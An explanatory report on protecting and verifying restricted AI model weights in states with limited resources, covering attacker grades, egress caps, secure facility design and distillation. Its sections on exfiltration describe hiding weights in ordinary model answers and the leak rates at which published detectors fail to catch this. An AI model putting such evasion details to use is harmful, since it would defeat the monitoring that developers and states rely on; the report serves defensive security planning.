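# Protecting and verifying restricted AI models in states with limited resources

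## What is a restricted AI model, and how does a state come to be responsible for one?

A restricted AI model is one that only approved parties may hold or use, because its developer or a government has judged that it could help someone mount a cyberattack, build a weapon or do harm on a similar scale. A state's ministry may, for example, pay for access to such a model running abroad, a foreign company may run one in a data centre on the state's territory, or a national laboratory may keep its own copy. The burden on the state differs greatly between these cases, depending mostly on where the model's weights are stored.

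### Weights, and why nobody can call a copy back

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, a long computation in which a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices stored mainly in data centres and, at the time, sometimes on researchers' laptops. Training a leading model takes far more chips than answering a request with it, but inference also needs the weights, so even a modest data centre that has never trained a model can hold the full set of weights a thief wants.

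Stealing a model's weights means copying a file. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the copy works just as well. The developer cannot turn the copy off. Thiergart named two consequences that she thought at least as bad as the loss of expensive property: the thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer no longer has any say in who uses the model or for what. The thief needs chips to run the model, a requirement that stops casual thieves but not a government or a gang with the money to rent servers.

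A developer can end access to a model it hosts. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the American company Anthropic switched off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models worldwide in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department demanded a licence for any foreign person's access. Anthropic could do this because its customers used the models as a service and did not have the weights, whereas such an order could not have removed stolen weights from a thief's hard drive.

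### Who imposes the restriction

A developer can restrict a model on its own, using contracts, identity checks and a list of approved customers. The developer's home government can restrict it through export controls, which require the developer to get a licence before giving a foreigner the model or access to it, as the June order did. A treaty could also restrict models, though this is only a proposal so far. States would agree on who may hold certain models and accept checks on one another.

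For a state that wants access, the practical difference is whom it has to satisfy. A developer will want to protect its property and reputation, and can close an account. A licensing government has its own foreign policy, and may care more about the state's alliances than about how well it secures its server rooms. Treaty partners would include rivals, who would be unlikely to accept assurances from a developer or a licensing government.

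Models whose weights the developer has published are outside the scope of this report. Anyone can download them, so there is nothing left to steal and no approved holder to check. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because the developer no longer controls the weights.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for letting weights spread widely instead of restricting them, with verifiable safeguards in the hardware that runs them. Its starting point is that most data centres in states outside the main computing powers lack GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) for training or advanced inference. This shortage also weakens the case for open weights, because a state without GPUs cannot run published weights at home and would have to rent machines from much the same foreign companies as before. The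 proposal also depends on checking chips wherever they are, which looks no easier than guarding a small number of copies of a model.

### Three arrangements

The least demanding arrangement is remote use, in which officials or firms send requests to a model that runs in another country. The weights never enter the state, so nobody can steal them there. A thief can still steal passwords and account keys, along with the questions staff have asked and the answers they received. With a working account, the thief can also use the model for the purposes that the restriction is meant to prevent.

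The developer, or whoever runs its servers, can usually read the traffic, so a ministry that asks about holes in its tax system may be telling a foreign company where they are. The ministry sees only the model's answers, not its weights, and largely has to trust the developer's account of the safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and access checks that limit what users get from the model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, warns that states which rely on foreign models may gain access while losing practical control over standards and safety mechanisms, according to 24tv.ua's *ООН призывает изменить направление развития ИИ*. The state itself has a small set of tasks. It has to decide who gets an account, verify users' identities, protect their devices, keep records of use, and have a plan for when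 the service stops.

Under foreign-run hosting, the weights are in the country but the state does not control them. A foreign company loads the model onto chips in a local data centre and sells the model's answers to customers, who may be anywhere. The country where the data centre stands is the host state, whoever owns the building. Its territory now holds a complete copy of the weights that could be stolen. The possible thieves include technicians, contractors and the spies of third countries. A prudent developer also has to include the host state's own agencies.

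The operator can see what customers send, unless it uses confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected part of the chip that even the operator cannot read. The host state can see the outside of the building, the power bill and the customs papers for the chips, but it learns what runs inside only if a law or contract obliges the operator to tell it. The state's duties are those that no company can take over: policing, courts, customs, and an authority with the right to enter the building. It must also leave the model's weights alone and make its promise to do so credible.

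Two governments can claim authority over such a site, because international law lets a state regulate both what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. To see how often this happens, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share of the value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all the projects, accounting for 5% of the value. These figures are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Still, many host states probably share authority over their most valuable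 data centres with the US government.

Richardson and colleagues consider an earlier proposal that operators could keep records, verify what AI companies do with the chips, and enforce rules. This is attractive for a host state with few inspectors because the operator already has the staff and the logs. But the operator also answers to its home government, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. Several American firms now sell "sovereign" versions of their products to worried governments. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found that these products give a state more domestic control over infrastructure and data but often change the form of its dependence.

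National custody places the heaviest burden on the state, because the state, or a body such as a national laboratory, holds the weights itself. The whole model can be stolen from there, and the state's own employees are the people best placed to steal it. The state can see every request and answer. It can also retrain the model, so it could remove the safeguards as easily as a thief could. The developer sees only what the state chooses to show. In remote use the state checks its users, but in national custody it must do all of the protecting and also persuade the developer, or the government that issued the licence, that there is still only one copy and that its staff use it as agreed.

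### What counts as limited resources

In this report, a limited-resource state is one that is short of money, specialists, AI chips, or agencies able to inspect and enforce. One of these shortages is enough, so a rich state can qualify.

Chips are the easiest of the four to count. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies to list their cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centres where customers can rent machines. Only 39 countries had a region, and only 30 had one with GPUs. Their paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, calls countries with chips suited to training the Compute North, those with chips better suited to inference the Compute South, and those with no public cloud AI chips the Compute Desert. The Compute South matters more to the security of weights than its modest chips suggest, because those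 chips are meant for running finished models.

A later Oxford census, which also covered European cloud companies, found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, 24 of which could support training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. South Africa was the only African country with any, and Brazil the only South American one. The 2023 count had also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, all of a 2017 model, and perhaps the later census no longer counted chips that old. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

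Counting regions overstates the rest of the world's share of computing power, since a region with a handful of old GPUs counts as much as one with many thousands of new ones. Measures of computing power show greater concentration. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The UN panel gave the same shares, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, but both sets of figures probably rest on the same data and so do not confirm each other. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides a better check, using customs records to estimate where chips have gone since 2022. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives an industry count of all data centres, including those not used for AI.

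| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, October 2023 | Cloud regions with GPUs | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| Later Oxford census, in ITPro | Cloud regions with AI chips | 26 | 22 | 84 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | Performance of known AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
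| Computer Weekly, 2026 | Power capacity of all data centres | 43% | 13% | 44% |

Zambia is a fair example of a state in the Compute Desert. It had no cloud region in the 2023 census, and Richardson and colleagues name it among the African countries where Chinese companies operate data centres. The scarcity is regional. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reckoned that all of Africa had about 80 of its GPUs before the company Cassava began to install 12,000 in five countries, according to Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. (The figure is hard to judge without knowing which GPUs Nvidia counted.)

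For a state in this position, remote use is likely to remain the only arrangement for some time. The World Bank comes close to recommending it. According to Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*, the bank advises developing countries to adapt existing models and to use several providers so that they can switch. Cheap electricity does not offer a quick alternative. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled 85 countries as sellers of computing and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20%, because everyone pays about the same for hardware. In his model, many developing countries are held back by a lack of institutional credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation and believable power contracts. A state without capable agencies can therefore end up with too few chips as well.

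Malaysia, a middle-income host, had only one cloud region with GPUs in October 2023, and those GPUs were a 2017 model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud arm and Microsoft have since opened or announced regions there. The machines now arriving belong largely to foreigners, and the state may not be able to tell what happens to them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia's own figures show $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

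Rich states have a different problem, because money may not produce security engineers and model testers as quickly as it produces data centres. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and no GPUs in the 2023 census. By June 2026, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranked it with the United States at the top of its list of places to build data centres, mainly because large projects there finish so quickly. Money explains at least part of that speed. The UN panel judged, again according to 24tv.ua, that most countries, including many developed economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most powerful models. The United States has the most AI researchers and developers, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some rich states also lack chips. *The Compute Coalition*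 lists Australia, Italy and South Korea as having no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

### Security and verification are separate tasks

Security means stopping theft, while verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is following an agreed rule. A state can have either without the other, though people often speak of them together as "safeguarding" a model.

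Suppose a national laboratory holds the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, on the condition that it uses the model only to examine the country's own power grid. The laboratory keeps the machines in a vault with no network connection and admits only four people, and nobody steals anything. Then a neighbouring country suffers a cyberattack, and the government that licensed the model asks whether the laboratory was involved. It was not, but although the laboratory kept the model secure, it has no evidence that an outsider could check to verify how the model was used.

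The same laboratory might have complete logs that the developer can read, chips that sign statements about the software they run (attestation), and regular visits from inspectors, so that everyone can see that it uses the model only for the power grid. If an administrator then copies the weights onto a drive and sells them, security has failed even though verification has worked. The logs of the laboratory's own use may show nothing wrong while the buyer runs the model in another country.

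Protection and verification can also interfere with each other. An inspector is one more person inside the secure facility, and a logging system that reports to the outside is one more connection that an attacker can try. Verification therefore adds complexity, whereas Thiergart advised cutting it radically for the most demanding level of protection, because every added part gives attackers another target. A state with a dozen qualified engineers would also have to staff both tasks from that group.

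## How are model weights stolen, and how much protection stops each attacker?

How many engineers a state needs to protect a model's weights depends on who it expects to try to steal them. Defences that keep out a hobbyist may not even detect a foreign intelligence service. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, an American research organisation, based the report on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies.

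### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories. Fifteen are ordinary hacking. The attacker uses a software flaw to run code, steals an employee's password, breaks the system that checks passwords, or bypasses it because someone configured it badly or left another copy of the weights in a less secure place. Attackers can use old flaws. The breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released.

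Another five methods are specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or learning from a model's answers. Three give the attacker data or networks that are normally out of reach, for instance by tapping a line or picking up signals that equipment leaks. Seven require someone on site, ranging from a planted device to a military takeover. Three go through suppliers. The last five target people and organisations, through bribes, extortion, pressure or an agent who applies for a job.

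Nearly half of the list therefore lies outside what a ministry's IT department normally handles. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a state that spends its whole budget on network security is no better protected against a technician who can be bribed. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed much more about how feasible it is to steal weights through physical attacks, supply-chain attacks or leaked signals, especially for the strongest attackers.

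RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. But the public record is a poor guide to how often strong attackers succeed, because most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. But RAND also warns that an organisation will find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets at home. Stronger security measures will not reassure a developer who has this worry about a host state.

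### Five grades of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND grades individual operations rather than organisations, because the same agency may spend a week on one target and years on another. The operational capacity grades run from OC1 to OC5, and each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on research secrets, reprints the definitions. The staff and budgets in the table are rough upper limits for one operation.

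| Grade | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Matching level, with some of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1: multi-factor login, regular updates, an established cloud provider |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
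| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3: insider-threat programme, copy-resistant access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4: output limits in hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5: a completely isolated network, eight layers |

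Insiders are in the same grade as crime syndicates because defending against them costs about as much, although an insider has far less money and far more access. Attackers at OC4 and above also have advantages that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A government that holds a restricted model should therefore treat an OC4 attack as an ordinary risk. The $10 million cost of such an attack offers little reassurance because, as RAND points out, states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so the next attack costs them much less than the first.

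Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, but no level guarantees protection. An SL4 system, for example, "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Even SL2 is demanding for a small team because it requires qualified staff to be available at all times, and keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees.

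There is little evidence about which security levels the leading developers have reached in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most of them "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, but they mean measures to protect research methods, and they did not inspect any developer. In 2024, many of RAND's experts also believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, present their system in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) as a way of moving from SL3 to SL4, which suggests that they see SL3 as a realistic starting point. If so, a licensing government that demanded SL4 from a small state might be asking for more than its own companies have achieved.

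### How long it takes to copy the file

A thief who has broken into the servers still has to get the weights out, and they make a large file. An egress limit takes advantage of this by capping how much data can leave a facility in a given time. The basic sum is:

time to copy = size of the weights / outgoing rate

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, is a file of 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes 93 days at 1 megabit a second but about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, so a thief with the faster connection could finish overnight.

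The cap must be high enough for the service to send its answers. Suppose a ministry's model writes 500 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), and each token takes 16 bits to send. The service then needs 500 × 50 × 16 = 400,000 bits a second, or 0.4 megabits a second. With the cap set at that rate, stealing the weights takes about 231 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection.

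A small state can set a lower cap on outgoing data because it sends out less. The ministry sends out about 4 gigabytes a day, whereas the traffic of inference providers is often hundreds of gigabytes, according to Rinberg and colleagues. A commercial service writing 500,000 answers at once would need a cap a thousand times higher than the ministry's, which would let a thief copy the same model in under six hours.

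The cap can be tighter still if the service compresses its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. If the ministry could compress each token to 4 bits, the 231 days would become about two and a half years. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very strict limit, so that it answers only short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user.

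But thieves can also compress weights, and by more than standard practice suggests. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold with little loss of accuracy, though the model needed some further training afterwards to restore it. They think up to 100-fold is possible. The original weights take 16 bits each, so a 16-fold reduction leaves about 1 bit per parameter and a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.16.

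They also give a formula for the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed, (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance that the defender notices the theft on any one day and T is the number of days it takes. The last column below assumes a p of 1% for illustration.

| Bits per parameter | Outgoing rate | Time to copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | over 99% |
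| 8 | 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 39% |
| 8 | 0.4 megabits a second | 231 days | 10% |
| 1 | 0.4 megabits a second | 29 days | 75% |
| 0.16 | 0.4 megabits a second | 5 days | 95% |

The bottom row is the least certain. The 16-fold result comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than the one in the example. The evidence that larger models compress better mostly concerns how closely the restored numbers match the originals, not how well the model works. Even so, a planner should probably count on weeks of delay from this cap rather than most of a year. The delay is also worthless at a site where no one reads the logs, because p is close to zero and the thief can take as long as the job needs.

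The calculation assumes that only text leaves the site. Backups, diagnostic logs, images and video need a higher limit, and a thief will look for any exemption the operator makes for them. In a shared commercial data centre, other customers' traffic uses the same external connection, so the operator has to cap outgoing data from the specific machines that hold the weights. The cap doesn't affect deliveries of new models, which are incoming.

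An egress limit does not stop someone from physically removing the weights. A person can carry out a terabyte in minutes on a drive that fits in a coat pocket. Brown and colleagues leave this out of their analysis, as do Rinberg and colleagues. A less secure backup in another building would also make the limit pointless.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each view may be right for some services, because the effect of these limits depends heavily on the number of users.

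### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Even if the cap is tight and someone inspects the outgoing traffic, a thief who controls the server can hide the file in the model's answers. The server slightly changes the model's word choices to encode the file, in a way that leaves each answer reading normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer decodes them.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this. A model chooses each token partly by chance, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same question and seed should give almost the same answer. A gateway logs every question, answer and seed. An isolated server then takes a random sample from the log and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. It can do this for a whole answer in one pass, which takes considerably less computation than generating the answer.

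Rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, this made more than one next token possible at about 2% of positions. The checking server therefore scores how plausibly rounding explains each unexpected token, and the thief can safely use only the variation that passes this check.

The researchers tested the scheme on four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, they calculated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry hidden data, which would make theft at least 200 times slower. If a service sends out about a terabyte a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

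The false alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 1% and the main text as 0.01%. If the ministry in the example checked every token, it would get up to 250 false alarms a second at the first rate and two or three at the second.

For the scheme to work, a small team would also have to protect the log and the checking server from tampering, keep the thief from predicting which answers the server will sample, and block every other route by which the weights could leave the building. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the state has a second copy to guard.

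Rinberg and colleagues had left each operator to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger a response. A year later, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. This rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest traffic streams and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. An operator could not have used this alarm, although the earlier estimate of how much could leak may still hold.

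Their replacement collects evidence across many answers. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding rarely produces, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ, which the system chooses before it sees the answer, sets how heavily to weigh the new evidence. Honest traffic gives the score no tendency to rise, but a steady excess of these mismatches drives it up. The system averages seven such scores, for different sizes of mismatch, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of even one false alarm then stays below 1% however long the system runs, as long as the traffic still resembles the honest traffic used to set it up.

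In simulated streams of 250 answers, the new method caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Results were mixed against thieves who knew the seed, who can confine the leak to places where honest runs also vary. The method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one Qwen model, but never caught one of 0.030 bits per token from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that Rinberg and colleagues used for their main result.

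Leaks this slow hardly threaten the weights of a small service. The ministry's 25,000 tokens a second would carry about 760 hidden bits a second, so the full file would take over 300 years to leak. After 100-fold compression it would still take nearly seven years, and both figures assume that the accomplice receives every answer. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than a second, and if that key opens a backup, the thief may need nothing else. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give a similar warning about small secrets.

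### Losses that leave the weights in place

A model's answers are also valuable because a developer can use them to train a weaker model, which is called distillation. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors can do it without permission. The copy is usually worse than the original and is unlikely to keep its safeguards. An egress limit does not prevent this, because the service is supposed to send out answers.

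The largest public claims come from American developers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). OpenAI made similar complaints to a US House committee that month. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

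These are accusations from competitors and a rival government. The three companies had not replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox that their gains were "substantial", but Anthropic could not measure them precisely. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American developers are also accused of using other people's data without permission.

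A limit on each account is weak protection because copiers can spread their requests over many accounts. The sixteen million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each over weeks or months, which a busy office worker could easily reach. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing many accounts. A ministry that sees only its own staff's use could not have done so, and would have to rely on the developer.

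Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic is assessing its own defences, and can presumably count only the harvesting it detects.

Unauthorised accounts are a problem even when nobody is copying the model. An approved user can sell a login, and the reseller networks show that people buy this access. For a state that only uses the model remotely, checking users and closing accounts quickly does more good than any measure for guarding weights.

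Research methods are the third thing a thief can take without touching the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights and define five security levels for them, separate from the five for weights. They list 44 methods of attack, including six specific to insights, such as drawing a researcher into conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A good idea may fit into a few sentences, so a limit on outgoing data cannot stop it from leaving. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of it. This starts as an informal habit at the second level, and by the fifth the measures include on-site living quarters and travel bans.

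Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately, while a stolen training method helps only someone who can train a model, who can then reuse it for every later model. Most limited-resource states will never hold a developer's training methods. A state with national custody may still learn some of them, because weights can reveal how the developer made them and because the developer may have to share techniques for running the model efficiently. The state would then need to protect its engineers' knowledge in addition to the data on its servers.

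### Whether AI makes strong attacks cheaper

RAND grades an operation by the people, time and money it takes, so the grade changes when a tool lets fewer people do the same work. RAND notes that standard testing kits already let people with very little expertise search systems for known flaws. Models that can find and exploit new flaws let such people do work that used to need a specialist, which is one reason for restricting these models. A thief can also use a stolen model of this kind to steal others.

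AI can probably help attackers most with the 15 ordinary hacking methods and with flaws in machine-learning software. It can replace some of the 90 extra specialists that an OC4 operation has over an OC3 one, but it cannot provide legal cover, a tap on a national telephone network or an agent with a staff pass. Criminal groups are therefore likely to gain the hacking skill of a state service but few of its other resources. A laboratory that planned for OC3 using the 2024 figures should assume that its network defences have become outdated faster than its locks and staff vetting.

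Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first. This helps a large developer more than a small state, because somebody still has to install and test each repair. In the LastPass case, a repair went unused for years. AI tools also create risks inside the organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with wide access to internal files may show staff information they aren't allowed to see.

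### Whether a poor state is the easier target

A thief would have no reason to attack the best-protected holder of a model if another holder had the identical file behind weaker defences. If the developer is at RAND's security level 4 (SL4) and a partner state's laboratory is at SL2, giving the laboratory a copy cuts the cost of stealing the model from more than $10 million to $1 million or less. The developer's own spending on security then protects very little.

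The weights of a current restricted model are worth as much to a thief in a poor state as in a rich one, and holding them gives intelligence services that previously ignored the country a reason to take an interest in it. A state that only uses the model remotely has less worth stealing, because it holds only accounts and conversations. A state that receives only older models also has somewhat less worth stealing, since weights lose value as better models appear.

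A small site can be easier to defend. It has fewer users, so it can set a tighter egress limit, and fewer people work near the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought that no more than a few tens of people should have authorised access. A large developer would have to make painful cuts to reach that number, but a small laboratory might start below it. However, a team of four would struggle to monitor its own members, and an OC3 attacker's $1 million budget could fund a very large bribe where engineers earn little. A small state is also less able to resist a powerful government that puts pressure on it or its suppliers.

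On balance, the claim is right about national custody and wrong about remote use. Foreign-run hosting, as in Malaysia, falls in between, because protection depends on both the company's network security and the host state's police, courts and customs. The danger comes from holding a model valuable enough to justify an OC4 operation behind defences built for OC2. National wealth is only a rough guide to this danger, because a rich state that is short of security engineers may face it too.

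## What does a secure facility need, and which parts can a small state supply?

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the most protective published plan for guarding a model while people use it. It describes a building that runs only finished models, on fixed software, with few outside connections and tight limits on who can enter. These restrictions remove much of what makes a data centre convenient. RAND aims for SL5, its highest level of protection, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It accepts that the restrictions limit the design's use elsewhere.

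RAND thinks that proven technology is enough to build such a facility today. Two years earlier it had judged SL5 impossible, and Thiergart still asked in her 2025 talk whether inference could continue at all at that level. The change probably comes more from a narrower task than from better defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the leading models and defend them against the strongest states. RAND's design doesn't attempt full use. It is still a plan, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps.

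### How a request enters and an answer leaves

RAND's design divides the facility into separate zones, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically get into the next. The zones are connected by data diodes, devices whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, for instance because one end of a fibre has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so in software, and an attacker who finds a flaw can rewrite its rules. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes how to build diodes from ordinary parts, so this part of the design need not use specialised equipment.

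Two old results in security theory explain the appeal of diodes. If no information can leave a system, its secrets stay safe even after an attacker takes it over, and if nothing can enter from less trusted machines, those machines cannot corrupt it. But a model that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so diodes can't guarantee that the weights stay inside, though they do limit the places where the weights could get out.

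With RAND's components, a request might travel like this (the exact order is illustrative):

1. An official's question arrives in an outer zone that holds no weights. Software there checks the official's account and logs the question.
2. A small program rewrites the question in a fixed format, such as plain text of limited length, and discards anything that doesn't fit.
3. The question crosses a diode into the inner zone, where the model runs. Nothing can travel back along this link.
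4. The model writes an answer, and another small program puts it into a fixed format.
5. The answer passes through a device that caps the outgoing rate, then crosses a second diode to the outer zone and reaches the official.

An attacker could still send commands in at step 3 and collect data at step 5. Step 5 is the only network route by which the weights can leave, so the egress limit from the previous section belongs there.

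RAND wants formal verification of the exchanges between zones because they have to work exactly as intended. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Such proofs become very hard as programs grow, so the design keeps features to a minimum. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. For example, if engineers prove that every answer has the right format, a thief may still be able to hide data in the choice of words.

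Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of attackers, and removed every step the service could do without. This left a custom-built system that runs intermittently, has fixed software and no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and needs very few people on site. They saw limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

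Some of these choices suit a small state well. A service with delayed responses could check a power grid's software overnight, though it would frustrate clerks who wanted an assistant at their desks. Having fewer people on site also reduces hiring and vetting. Custom design is the difficult part because it needs scarce engineers, unless a supplier or a group of states pays for one design and builds it several times.

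### What has to start years ahead

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers a developer's whole operation, including training and research. The preliminary draft gives extra guidance on 43 controls, in ten families, from a catalogue by NIST, the American standards institute. These are only the controls with long lead times, and a developer would need many ordinary ones as well. Thiergart and colleagues want leading developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

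The draft puts all systems that touch the weights in a "weight enclave", a separate network inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. A state with one site avoids a problem these restrictions create for large developers, who want to train a model across several sites.

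The building is difficult to change later. The secure area needs unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, interlocking doors at each entrance, and shielding against radio signals that equipment leaks. The shielded racks in the enclave must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS, warns that adding security after construction is more expensive than designing it in, and sometimes impossible. A host state that has already approved several ordinary data centres may have missed the cheapest time to require this security.

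Chips take even longer because the manufacturer has to design the security features into the silicon before production. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell buyers to state their needs while the chip is still being designed. The manufacturer may consider requests from a developer that orders hundreds of thousands of chips, but a state that orders a few dozen will have to wait for features that larger customers have asked for.

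The third item that takes a long time to put in place is a trustworthy workforce. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and even they need a second authorised person present. The employer rescreens them every 13 months and watches for warning signs in between. A state needs much longer to build an office that can investigate these workers than to buy the site's doors.

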